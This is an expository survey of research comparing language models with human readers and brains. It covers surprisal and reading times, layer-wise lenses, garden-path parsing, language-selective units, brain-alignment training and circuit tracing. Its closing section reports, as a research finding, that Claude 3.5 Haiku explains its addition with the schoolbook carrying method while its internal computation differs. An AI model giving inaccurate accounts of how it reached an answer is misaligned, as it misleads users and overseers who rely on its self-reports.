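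To find out why, Oh and Schuler looked at the words on which the larger models did worst. Regressions on these models' surprisal predicted reading times that were too short for nouns and adjectives, especially in proper names, and, to compensate, too long for function words. Oh and Schuler concluded that large models have memorized so much text that they predict such nouns and adjectives more easily than people do. For example, a model trained on thousands of articles about a minor politician will give the surname a high probability after the first name, but most readers will never have heard of the person.

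Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, followed models through training and found that the fit to reading times peaks early, then levels off or declines while text prediction continues to improve. On three of four datasets, the peak coincided with the rapid appearance of specialized attention heads. Some of these, called induction heads, promote copying. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and A occurs again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Switching off individual heads had mixed effects on the fit, but a training penalty that discouraged such heads from forming reduced the later decline. Aoyama and Wilcox infer that the heads change what the model learns afterward, and that this later learning makes it less like a human reader. Their account is compatible with Oh and Schuler's, since memorized names may be one of the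 things a model learns late.

### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

Both of these studies used the probabilities that a model outputs after its last layer. It is also possible to extract a prediction from an earlier layer. Every layer adds its results to the residual stream, so the vector in the middle of the stack is a partial sum of the final one. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes that partial sum and skips the remaining layers:

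p_l = softmax(LayerNorm(h_l) W_U).

Here h_l is the vector after layer l, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies after its last layer, W_U is the table of numbers that turns a vector into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Middle layers may store information in a slightly different format, which the logit lens would misread. The tuned lens, from 2023, therefore first applies a linear map to h_l, trained separately for each layer to bring that layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one.

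*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) applied these lenses to 21 open models and compared each layer's surprisal with 15 human datasets. The last layer was seldom the best predictor of the human data. The table gives the average gain in log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000, using the logit lens for four of the datasets. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

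| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, newspaper editorials | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading, stories | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, same stories | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| N400, one of several datasets | 0.9 | 9.9 | 27.7 |

Gaze durations and self-paced reading times, which are fast measures, fit the earlier layers better. Maze times and the N400, the brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word, generally fit the later ones. The two rows for the stories are the most persuasive evidence because they use the same text and differ only in the task. N400 recordings often cover only the last word of a sentence, but the pattern persisted when the team compared only words at the ends of sentences or clauses. However, the earliest layers fitted best in one N400 dataset, and slower eye-movement measures, such as time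 spent looking at a word again, did not clearly follow the pattern.

With the best layer of each model, larger models fitted the human data as well as smaller ones or better, except on the Maze times for the stories, where they still did worse. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that large models contain smaller, more human-like ones. The improvement was greatest for long, rare words, which supports Oh and Schuler's explanation, since the earlier layers gave these words lower probabilities than the final layer did.

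The word "human-like" in the title is too strong. The earliest layers' surprisal resembles that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one alone, and the resemblance declines steadily with depth. Early layers may therefore resemble a reader's first glance only because both make little use of context. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that people use little context because their working memory is limited. An early layer uses little because few layers have yet combined information from different words. Surprisal can't distinguish these causes. The model also never uses the probabilities that a lens extracts from a layer's vector. It passes the vector itself to the next layer, so the lens shows what one could predict from the vector, not a prediction that the model made.

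### Choosing the best layer after the fact

The claim about size has a statistical weakness. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, note that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each dataset and measure, then reported its fit on the same data. If many layers are about equally good, the highest score will partly reflect luck, and a model with 64 layers has more chances of a lucky score than a model with 12. Choosing the best layer this way could therefore make large models look better even if none of their layers matched the human data any more closely.

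Kuribayashi and colleagues offer a partial defence. They counted how many inner layers of the larger models beat the best last layer of any model in the same family. On the five datasets they checked, the share was typically about 80%, far too high to come from a few layers doing well by chance. But the share varied widely, and on the newspaper data one Pythia model had no such layer under the logit lens. In a further test on 13 languages, the best layer usually came before the last but was deeper than in English, and larger models still did worse in several languages.

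A better test is to choose the layer on some texts and score it on others. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, did this with 12 newer models and people reading English as a second language. They chose the layer on 11 texts, tested it on the twelfth, and repeated this for each text. The chosen inner layer generally beat the last one, but only slightly. The link between speed and depth also held up fairly well. Total gaze duration, which includes later returns to a word, fitted deeper layers than first-pass gaze did in all 12 models for readers with large vocabularies, and in ten for readers with small ones. The advantage of inner layers appears to be real, but the claim that larger models have the more human-like inner layers still needs the same test.

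Surprisal reduces each prediction to a single number, while a layer's activations contain much more information. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) used activations to predict eye movements in five languages. Early layers predicted first fixations and gaze durations better than surprisal did, but surprisal was better at predicting total reading time. The early-layer result warrants the same caution as brain scores. According to Riccio and Maturo, another group found that vectors from larger models improve the fit largely because they have more dimensions, and that untrained networks of the same size reproduce much of it.

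### How deep in the network a word resolves

Two words can have the same surprisal even if the model's prediction is nearly complete after a few layers for the first word and keeps changing until the last layer for the second. If predictions that take the model more layers also take people more effort, people should read the second word more slowly. Riccio and Maturo tested this with a measure they call resolution depth.

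They used the tuned lens to calculate a word's surprisal s_i at every layer i, starting with the input vector, s_0. For a network with L layers, resolution depth is the average position at which the surprisal changes, weighted by the size of each change:

D = Σ_i v_i |s_i − s_(i−1)| / Σ_i |s_i − s_(i−1)|, where v_i = (i − ½) / L.

In a network with four layers, the steps lie at depths 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Suppose that two words' surprisals both fall from 10 bits to 3, with the first running 10, 4, 3, 3, 3 and the second running 10, 10, 9, 8, 3. The first word has D = (6 × 0.125 + 1 × 0.375) / 7 = 0.16, and the second has D = (1 × 0.375 + 1 × 0.625 + 5 × 0.875) / 7 = 0.77.

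Riccio and Maturo used 81,957 words from eight English datasets and ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. They controlled for final surprisal, uncertainty about the next word, word length, word frequency, the total amount of change across layers, and the surprisal at the best single layer. They chose that layer on training data and scored every regression on text it had not been fitted to, to avoid the objection they had raised.

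People read words with a high D more slowly than equally surprising words with a low D, and they also read the next word more slowly. The effect is small and varies across datasets. Adding D improved the log-likelihood by 0.26 thousandths of a nat per word (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), compared with 12.05 for ordinary surprisal. GPT-2's gain came almost entirely from one dataset and Pythia's from another. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight datasets as a sample of possible datasets, the average gain was 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

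Part of that unevenness comes from the method. Every extra predictor makes a regression slightly worse on new text unless it carries enough information, and this effect is largest in the smallest datasets. Riccio and Maturo measured it by shuffling the order of the layers before calculating D. The true order did better than the shuffled one in seven of the eight datasets, so D probably carries some information about readers. Untrained networks, which they could examine only with the logit lens, showed no gain.

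Short, common function words tend to resolve late. In one dataset, the typical late words were words such as "and", "in" and "to", which often begin a new phrase, and a reader may also pause there to work out how the sentence continues. Riccio and Maturo offer two explanations for the link. Human expectations may lie between those of the different layers, in which case D only improves the estimate of a word's probability. Or some words may require more computation than others with the same probability, for both readers and models. Only the second explanation would mean that the processing itself is similar. To tell the two apart, Riccio and Maturo propose experiments that vary the computation while keeping the probability fixed.

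### When the reader takes the wrong path

Most readers of "The horse raced past the barn fell" take "raced" as the main verb and stumble at "fell". The sentence is grammatical and means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence. They measure the difficulty by comparing reading times at "fell" and the next few words with those in "The horse that was raced past the barn fell", where "that was" prevents the mistake.

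Theories of the slowdown differ on how many parses, or grammatical analyses, a reader keeps at once. In serial theories, a reader builds one parse at a time. When "fell" doesn't fit, the reader has to repair that parse or reanalyse the words, which takes time. In parallel theories, a reader keeps several parses with different weights, and "fell" shifts the weight from one to another.

Surprisal theory fits the parallel view and makes a numerical prediction. Suppose that before "fell" a reader gives the correct parse a probability of 1/64, and that "fell" has a probability of 1/8 under this parse and can't occur under the other. Its overall probability is then 1/512, which is a surprisal of 9 bits. In the version with "that was", only the correct parse is available, so the surprisal of "fell" is 3 bits. The garden path therefore adds 6 bits, which is the surprisal of the correct parse.

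One can test whether surprisal explains the slowdown in garden-path sentences by estimating how much each bit of surprisal slows readers in ordinary sentences, then using a model's surprisal to predict the garden-path slowdown. Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen found in 2021 that predictions from neural language models severely underestimate it. Huang and colleagues confirmed this in 2024 with a much larger dataset, which had 24 sentence pairs for each of three constructions and 220 to 440 readers per sentence. According to Yoshida and colleagues, surprisal predicted only a tenth to a thirtieth of the delay. Many researchers concluded that surprisal alone cannot account for the difficulty and that reanalyzing the sentence must add to it.

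Slightly different expectations would not close the gap, because bits measure probability on a logarithmic scale. If a model gives the correct parse a probability of 1/4, the garden path adds 2 bits of surprisal. Ten times the slowdown, at the same slowdown per bit, would require 20 bits, or a probability of about one in a million.

### A model trained on the slowdown

The failure could still come from the models' probabilities rather than the theory. To test this, Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 so that its surprisal would predict people's reading times in Huang's sentences. They tested it on sentences whose ambiguous verbs and critical words had not appeared in the training set. The table shows what share of the human slowdown the smallest GPT-2 predicted at the word after the one that resolves the ambiguity.

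| Construction | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | 15% | 73% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 also misranked the constructions by how much they slow readers. People slow down most in the "fed" sentences and least in the "found" ones, and the fine-tuned model reproduced this order. When the team trained the model only on "fed" sentences, its predicted slowdown for "found" sentences rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds, so what it learned extended beyond the construction it was trained on. The model also predicted reading times in ordinary text better than it had before fine-tuning.

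But the method could not reproduce every kind of reading difficulty. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". According to most explanations, this is because the reader has to recall "the reporter" from further back in the first version. After training on such sentences, even the best model reproduced only 22% of the difference, and its fit to ordinary reading times mostly got worse.

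These results show that surprisal can in principle explain most of the garden-path slowdown, which weakens the argument for a separate process of reanalysis. They are much weaker evidence that language models resemble readers, because GPT-2 produced the right probabilities only after training on human reading times, which also made it worse at predicting text. If surprisal theory is correct, readers apparently give the unexpected parse a far lower probability than a model trained only on text does. Yoshida and colleagues worry that the theory may be impossible to refute if researchers can train a model until it fits the data.

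Other researchers also explain slower reading of misleading sentences by belief updating, but doubt that surprisal, which is calculated from a word's probability, is the right measure. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) attributes the slowdown to changes in beliefs about syntax in particular. Surprisal combines these with changes in beliefs about meaning, topic and everything else that affects the next word.

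A model's layers may also provide a better measure than its output alone. In a later study that Riccio and Maturo describe, Kuribayashi and others found that later layers fit reading times better where the grammar is difficult, the reverse of the usual pattern. Measuring how much the model's prediction changes between its first and last layers also improved the fit for garden-path sentences.

### Two readings inside a model

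None of these measures shows whether a model represents one parse or several. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for the parses directly. They mainly studied Pythia-70m, a very small model, but also the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. One of their sentences begins "After the politician signed the bill". The next token can be a comma if "the bill" is what the politician signed, or "was" if "the bill" is the subject of the next clause. The difference between the probabilities the model gives to the comma and to "was" measures which reading it favours.

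Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations x as a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs x from the list:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e),  x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts the W's and b's so that x̂ is close to x while few features are active. Ideally, each feature then stands for one thing. To estimate how much a feature affects the choice between the comma and "was", the researchers multiplied the feature's activation by the rate at which the difference between their probabilities changes with that activation, averaging the rate over several activation levels.

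This gave 65 influential features for sentences like the one about the politician and 155 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song". Many features in the early layers respond to single words. Later layers contain features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses, which a linguist would also need to tell the readings apart. But some influential features have no obvious connection with either reading. One responds only to the word "the", and others have no clear interpretation.

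Hanna and Mueller then switched on the subject features at "bill" and switched off the object features. They also moved the end of the clause from "bill" back to "signed". Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma, whereas changing the same number of random features had no effect. The reverse change worked on the sentences about the guitarist. The model therefore uses these features, but they do not account for all of its behaviour.

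In the ambiguous sentences, an average of more than half of the features for each reading were active at once, and a probe trained to identify grammatical relations also assigned some probability to each reading. In this respect the model is closer to parallel theories of human parsing than to serial ones. Keeping both readings active may partly explain why its surprisal is too low, since a model that still gives weight to the less likely reading has less to change when that reading proves correct. But the features could be active together without competing, and Hanna and Mueller found no evidence either way on whether the model represents the two readings as mutually exclusive.

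### Whether the model repairs its parse

People do not always recover fully from a garden path. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", many answer yes when asked whether the boy fed the chicken, even though the sentence means that somebody fed the chicken to him. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma 2 similar questions about other garden-path sentences. It answered 83.3% of the questions correctly for the type with "knew" and 70.9% for the type with "signed", where guessing would give 50%.

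They then checked whether the model reached these answers through its earlier parse. It should reuse the subject and object features that had guided its predictions if it repaired the parse, or compute new grammatical features if it reanalysed the sentence. They found neither. The features the model used to answer overlapped with the earlier ones by 0% for one type of sentence and 0.2% for the other, and changing the earlier ones hardly affected accuracy. The most influential features had little to do with grammar. Some promoted the answer "Yes" and were otherwise active on phrases like "Certainly" and "Of course".

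That looks unlike human reanalysis, in which a reader builds a new structure and answers from it. But the test used questions asked after the sentence, so it didn't measure what happens when the model reads the misleading word. A model might adjust its parse at that word and then answer the question some other way. Hanna and Mueller also concede that their method may have missed a reanalysis. A left-to-right transformer can't change the vectors of earlier words, so any repair has to happen in the vectors of later words.

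### Attention as memory retrieval

Some reading difficulty comes from memory, as in the sentences about the reporter and the senator. Theories of cue-based retrieval hold that when readers reach a verb, they search memory for a subject with matching features, and that similar nouns interfere with the search. In "The key to the cabinets are rusty", readers who reach "are" search for a plural subject. "Cabinets" is plural, though it isn't the subject, so people read the ungrammatical "are" faster than they do after "The key to the cabinet".

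Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis proposed a transformer's matching of queries against keys as a model of this retrieval. In *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (2021), they showed that GPT-2's surprisal at the verb reproduces this speed-up. The wrong verb is less surprising to the model when the other noun matches it. They found the same effect for reflexive pronouns, such as "themselves".

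They also measured the entropy of attention over the nouns, which is higher when attention is divided more evenly. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on "key" and 0.1 on "cabinets", the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it divides its attention equally, much as a reader might be torn between the two nouns, the entropy is 1 bit. Some specialized heads in GPT-2 showed patterns consistent with interference from similar nouns. These patterns came from training on next-word prediction, since nobody had programmed GPT-2 to retrieve words by their features.

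The likeness between some GPT-2 attention heads and human retrieval is more specific than a match in surprisal, because it concerns a step in the computation. But such a head is only one of many influences on the probability of the verb, and the likeness depends on finding the right heads. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, therefore used a model with a much more restricted memory, closer to what the psychological theories assume, and it too reproduced interference.

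## Disabling language-selective units in a model

A stroke can leave people unable to produce or understand sentences but still able to do arithmetic and work out what someone else believes. Researchers can look for a similar separation in a language model by disabling some of its units and measuring which abilities it loses. Disabling a few hundred well-chosen units can ruin a model's grammar. Its reasoning may survive, as a patient's often does, depending on how the researchers choose the units.

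### Patients who reason without language

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a patient with aphasia who had lost the use of grammar but could still reason about causes and about other people's beliefs. "Agrammatic but numerate", a later paper by Varley and colleagues, reported similar patients who could still do mathematics. Damage that spreads beyond the language areas often affects other abilities too, so the informative patients are those whose other abilities remain intact.

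Brain scans support the same conclusion. In *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) review evidence that the language network handles both speech and writing. Arithmetic, computer code and other demanding problems mostly engage the multiple demand network instead, and thinking about other people's thoughts engages the theory of mind network.

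This evidence comes largely from adults who learned to reason while they had language, so it doesn't show whether they could have learned to reason as well without language. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) recommends studying that question directly, for example by relating children's growing language abilities to the rest of their thinking.

### The localizer

The exact position of the language network varies from person to person, so neuroscientists find it with a test called a localizer. The test compares brain responses to sentences with responses to strings of nonwords, such as "lut ree umly lond". Both involve looking at letters, so the comparison removes most of the response to print.

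AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the same test on language models. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve nonwords, and recorded every unit at the output of every layer. For each unit they calculated

t = (m_S − m_N) / √(v_S/240 + v_N/240),

where m_S and m_N are the unit's average activations for sentences and nonwords, and v_S and v_N are the variances. If a unit averages 2.0 for sentences and 1.5 for nonwords, with a variance of 1 for each (invented numbers), t is about 5.5. The units with the highest t are the model's language units. The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 32 layers with 4,096 outputs each, or 131,072 units, so its top 1% contains 1,310.

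The team studied 18 models, ten in each experiment. In the language experiment, they disabled the top 1% of language units or, for comparison, the same number of units chosen at random from the rest. They tested the models on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, two sets of grammar tests, and on GLUE, which tests broader understanding of text. The table gives the average scores of the ten models.

| Test | Intact | Random 1% disabled | Language 1% disabled |
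|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8% | 78.0% | 34.4% |
| BLiMP | 82.7% | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| GLUE | 56.5% | 54.0% | 41.3% |

In BLiMP, a model chooses between two sentences, so guessing scores 50%. The damaged models had lost about three quarters of their advantage over guessing. Some models depended on very few units. Disabling 46 language-selective units in Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, cut its average over the three tests from 69.7% to 45.4%, while disabling 46 random units made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 lost less than two points when the team disabled the same proportion of its units.

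The random units are an imperfect control because the team did not match their usual activity to that of the language units. Removing a very active unit may disturb later layers more, whatever the unit responds to. But the language units, like the brain's language network, respond most to sentences, less to scrambled words or to sentences with nonsense in place of the content words, and least to scrambled nonwords. The units also respond only weakly to equations and code.

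The language units predicted brain activity better than random units did, but only when the encoding model used few units. When it used 1% of a model's units, the advantage was no longer significant on either of two fMRI datasets. The information that predicts brain activity is probably spread so widely that almost any thousand units contain most of it. If so, the model's match with the brain is not specific to the units that matter most for its grammar.

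### Units for reasoning and social thought

AlKhamissi and colleagues also borrowed the localizers for the other two brain networks. For the multiple demand network, they compared hard sums with easy ones. For the theory of mind network, they compared ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or written record. Both kinds of story involve a representation that no longer matches the world, but only the false-belief stories are about what someone thinks.

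These localizers worked much less reliably. Disabling the selected units caused the expected specific damage in three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for social reasoning. Some of these successes are doubtful. Llama 2 13B, one of the three models for mathematics, answered only 29% of the four-choice questions correctly before any units were disabled. Guessing would score 25%, so it had little ability to lose. In Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, disabling the social units cut accuracy on false-belief questions from 51% to 18%, but disabling random units had the same effect.

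A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had no better results with 11 language models and five models that also take images. Disabling the selected units generally reduced performance no more than disabling random ones. On one mathematics test, disabling the least active units reduced performance the most. The units the arithmetic localizer selected mattered more for social reasoning than those the social localizer selected.

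Either the models have no separate units for these abilities, or the localizers fail to find them. A localizer can select a unit that is more active during hard sums because the numbers are longer, even if the unit doesn't help add them. Choosing units by their effect on the answer avoids this problem.

### Whether reasoning survives

EPFL, the Swiss university where AlKhamissi works, quotes a researcher comparing the damaged models to stroke patients, who "often have severe language impairments while everything else is intact". *The LLM Language Network* is more cautious, acknowledging that the separation of language from other abilities "is not evident in LLMs", because a model that can't understand a sentence can't do any task given in words. An examiner can test a patient without words, using a sum in digits or a story in pictures. AlKhamissi suggests a similar test for models that accept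 images, disabling the language units and then setting a visual task.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a much cleaner separation in six text models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each MLP unit's contribution to the answer much as Hanna and Mueller had for features, but used the difference in the unit's activation between the two problems instead of the activation itself.

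They did this for 46 tasks, disabled the top 0.1% of units for each task in turn, and measured the effect on all the other tasks. The table shows the average loss of accuracy.

| Units chosen for a task in | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
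| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

If damage to some units harms grammar but spares arithmetic, grammar might simply be more fragile. If damage to other units harms arithmetic but spares grammar, fragility can't explain both results, which makes them stronger evidence together that the two abilities rely on different units. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

Some of the agreement within domains is unsurprising, because the tasks overlap. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word like "this" or "these", and several arithmetic tasks pose the same kinds of sum in digits and in words. Shared vocabulary could also make tasks in one domain look alike. Han and colleagues reply that GPT-2, which represents word meanings but could not solve the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. They also acknowledge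 that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so their assignment to brain networks is a hypothesis.

The way they disabled units raises another doubt. They mainly gave each unit the activation it would have on the other problem of the pair. A unit that tracks grammar should have almost the same activation for 86 + 15 as for 86 + 16, so the swap would barely change it, and the model could still do the arithmetic even if it needed that unit. However, the results were similar when they set the units to zero or to their average activation, which are harsher tests.

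The two groups probably disagree about reasoning because they disabled different units. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with nonwords, which selects units that distinguish language from gibberish, and every verbal task may need those. Han and colleagues used pairs that select units for particular choices, such as singular or plural, and a model can lose these and still process the question. Their damaged models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned well. When AlKhamissi and colleagues had a damaged Llama 3.1 continue "The quick brown fox", it produced "of An O of An O of". People with agrammatic aphasia instead tend to keep content words and drop words like "of".

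### When the resemblance appears in training

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal competence (knowing a language's rules and patterns) from functional competence (using language to reason and act in the world). If the brain's language network mainly supports formal competence, a model should become more similar to that network while it learns grammar, and the similarity should stop increasing once the model has little grammar left to learn.

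AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Language to Cognition* on eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each saved at 34 points in training. For each saved copy, they used the localizer to select 128 language units and measured how well those units predicted brain activity in five datasets, holding out whole stories or topics for testing.

The brain scores barely changed during the first 128 million tokens, then rose steeply and peaked between two and eight billion. They stayed level or declined for the rest of the 300 billion. Grammar scores levelled off at about four billion tokens, while scores on world knowledge and commonsense reasoning kept rising. During training, brain scores followed grammar scores more closely than the other two.

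*From Language to Cognition* concludes that formal competence drives the resemblance. The timing is suggestive, but anything a model learns early and then stops improving at, such as the rough meanings of common words, would show the same curve. The brain scores began to rise before the grammar scores, which is the wrong order if grammar is the cause. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that this is because grammar tests mark answers only as right or wrong, and so detect gradual learning late. Brain scores on the 2021 passages also hardly depended on word order, which is surprising if grammar produces them.

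Untrained models' brain scores were about half those of trained models, even when the researchers held out whole topics. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to how attention and position vectors combine information across words. But Feghhi and colleagues had traced the untrained GPT-2's success on the 2021 passages to sentence length and position.

An intervention could separate grammar from other things that models learn early. *From Language to Cognition* cites earlier work in which removing syntactic information from trained models lowered their brain scores. Merlin and Toneva instead removed the match with the brain to see how this affected the model's language.

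### Training a model to predict the brain badly

Merlin and Toneva started from BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. For brain data, they used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading 11 stories from a radio show. They attached a second output to each model, a linear layer called the brain head, which predicts the recordings from the model's activations. Training then minimized two losses together,

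L = 0.1 L_word + 10 L_brain,

where L_word is the usual loss for predicting words and L_brain is minus the average squared correlation between predicted and measured brain activity. Squaring matters because a prediction that is reliably upside down contains as much information as a correct one.

Minimizing L_brain in the ordinary way would make the model predict the brain better. Gradient reversal prevents this. During training, software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss (the gradient) and moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. The brain head receives this signal unchanged and learns to predict the recordings as well as it can. Before the signal passes back into the language model, the software flips its sign. Leaving aside refinements of the training procedure, the updates are

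head weights: φ ← φ − η × 10 ∂L_brain/∂φ

model weights: θ ← θ − η (0.1 ∂L_word/∂θ − 10 ∂L_brain/∂θ),

where η sets the size of each step. The head keeps searching for information about the brain's response, and the model keeps changing its activations so that the head can't find any. The word loss meanwhile pushes the model to go on predicting text.

Training like this could harm a model regardless of what the recordings contained. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained control models the same way, but with the brain images shuffled so that they no longer matched the text. They compared the two kinds of model only where training on the real recordings had significantly lowered the brain score and both models predicted words in unseen parts of the stories about equally well. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* chapter, six of the eight readers met both conditions.

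The researchers compared the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, word forms, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. They report the losses as win rates, meaning how often one model beat the other by a statistically significant margin. A win rate measures how consistent the harm is but not how large, because a small, reliable loss of accuracy counts as much as a large one.

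Averaged over all models and recordings, the control models won significantly more often. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama with both sets of recordings. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with the chapter (p = 0.055), and results were inconsistent for the radio stories, where training had lowered the brain score less. None of the five areas of language showed a significant difference on average, although all five did for BERT trained on the chapter.

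### What the training removed

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for a model's linguistic competence. A simpler explanation is that the training removed linguistic information that brains and models both need. Suppose a reader's brain responds differently to nouns and verbs. To keep the head from predicting that response, training has to make the model's activations for nouns and verbs more alike. The model then does worse on any test that depends on the difference. The lost information is enough to explain this, without any separate effect of resembling a brain.

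The design of the tests makes this explanation more likely. The benchmark trains probes on a model's activations, for example to label a word as a singular noun. It therefore measures how easily a probe can recover linguistic information, which is close to what gradient reversal is designed to reduce. The models still predicted words about as well as the controls did. If competence includes this use of language, the experiment is evidence against the claim that competence requires brain alignment, at least on the kind of text the models were trained with.

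Shuffled recordings can't separate the two explanations, because they contain almost no information about the text for the training to remove. A better control would replace the recordings with data that reflects the text but doesn't come from a brain. Antonello and Huth used features from an English-to-German translation program to make a similar point about brain scores. If training a model to hide those features did comparable harm, the harm would come from losing what both programs encode about English, and it wouldn't show that a model must resemble a translation program to know English.

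Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the recordings better. These models did better than the shuffled controls in every combination of model and recordings. This result fits both explanations, since a model may learn something about language from brain recordings. Their advantage over the original models, which had no extra training, was significant in only four of the six combinations.

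The study adds evidence that brain scores alone can't provide, since information in a model could predict brain activity well even if it were useless to the model. The losses from disabling the units suggest that at least some of the overlap concerns language. Some may still come from simpler properties of the text, since sentence length predicts brain activity and is also one of the benchmark's tests.

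### From damage to mechanism

Tosato and colleagues argued that similar effects from comparable disturbances would suggest that a model and a person share an algorithm. The strength of this evidence depends on how fine-grained the damage is. Suppose each of the two Fibonacci programs has a separate routine that writes its answer in words. Disabling that routine leaves both programs able to calculate the number but unable to express it. Both programs then show the same pattern of damage, even though they share only a division between calculating and writing.

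More precise damage would distinguish the two programs. Suppose a single addition comes out 1 too high when each program calculates the tenth number. The first program uses that number in everything that follows, so its twentieth number is 89 too high. The second calculates the tenth number 89 separate times, so an error in one of those calculations raises its twentieth number by only 1.

Most existing comparisons of models and patients are coarse. Han and colleagues found good evidence that large models, like brains, separate language from several kinds of reasoning. They compare this to convergent evolution, such as bats and birds evolving wings independently. The analogy is apt, but it supports only a general similarity, since a bat's wing is skin stretched over long fingers and a bird's is made of feathers.

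Differences between a model's impairments and a stroke patient's are also hard to interpret, because the damage is so different. A stroke destroys neighbouring tissue regardless of its function, and the brain may reorganize before anyone tests the patient. Researchers select units by their function, disable them wherever they are in the model, and test it immediately.

Some patients with aphasia understand "The lawyer saved the author" but confuse who saved whom in "The author was saved by the lawyer". If disabling the units that track who does what to whom made a model fail on the same constructions as these patients, in the same order of difficulty, this would be much better evidence of a shared procedure than a general loss of grammar would be.

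## Adding two numbers and explaining how it was done

Schools teach a fixed procedure for addition, so researchers can compare a model's steps with steps people can write down. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one, and adding the tens. Researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside the model and found a different method.

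### Tracing one answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal features that contributed to one output, with links showing how strongly each feature influenced later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build them.

The researchers first train a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It uses sparse features, like the autoencoders in Hanna and Mueller's study of garden-path sentences, but it reproduces what the MLPs compute from their input instead of reconstructing the input itself:

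a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l),  ŷ_l = Σ_(k≤l) D_(k→l) a_k.

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l is the list of features, and ŷ_l replaces that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and E and D are tables of learned numbers. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and about 235 of them were active at a typical token.

The researchers then build a graph for a single prompt. They copy the attention weights from the original model and add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, so the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. With attention fixed, a feature's direct influence on a later one is its activation times the strength of the connection between them. Software removes the least important nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of them and reduces the behaviour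 explained by about 20%. Researchers label the remaining features, mostly by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

The substitute might reach the same output as the original model by a different process, so the researchers test each graph by changing features in the original. The graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" had features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

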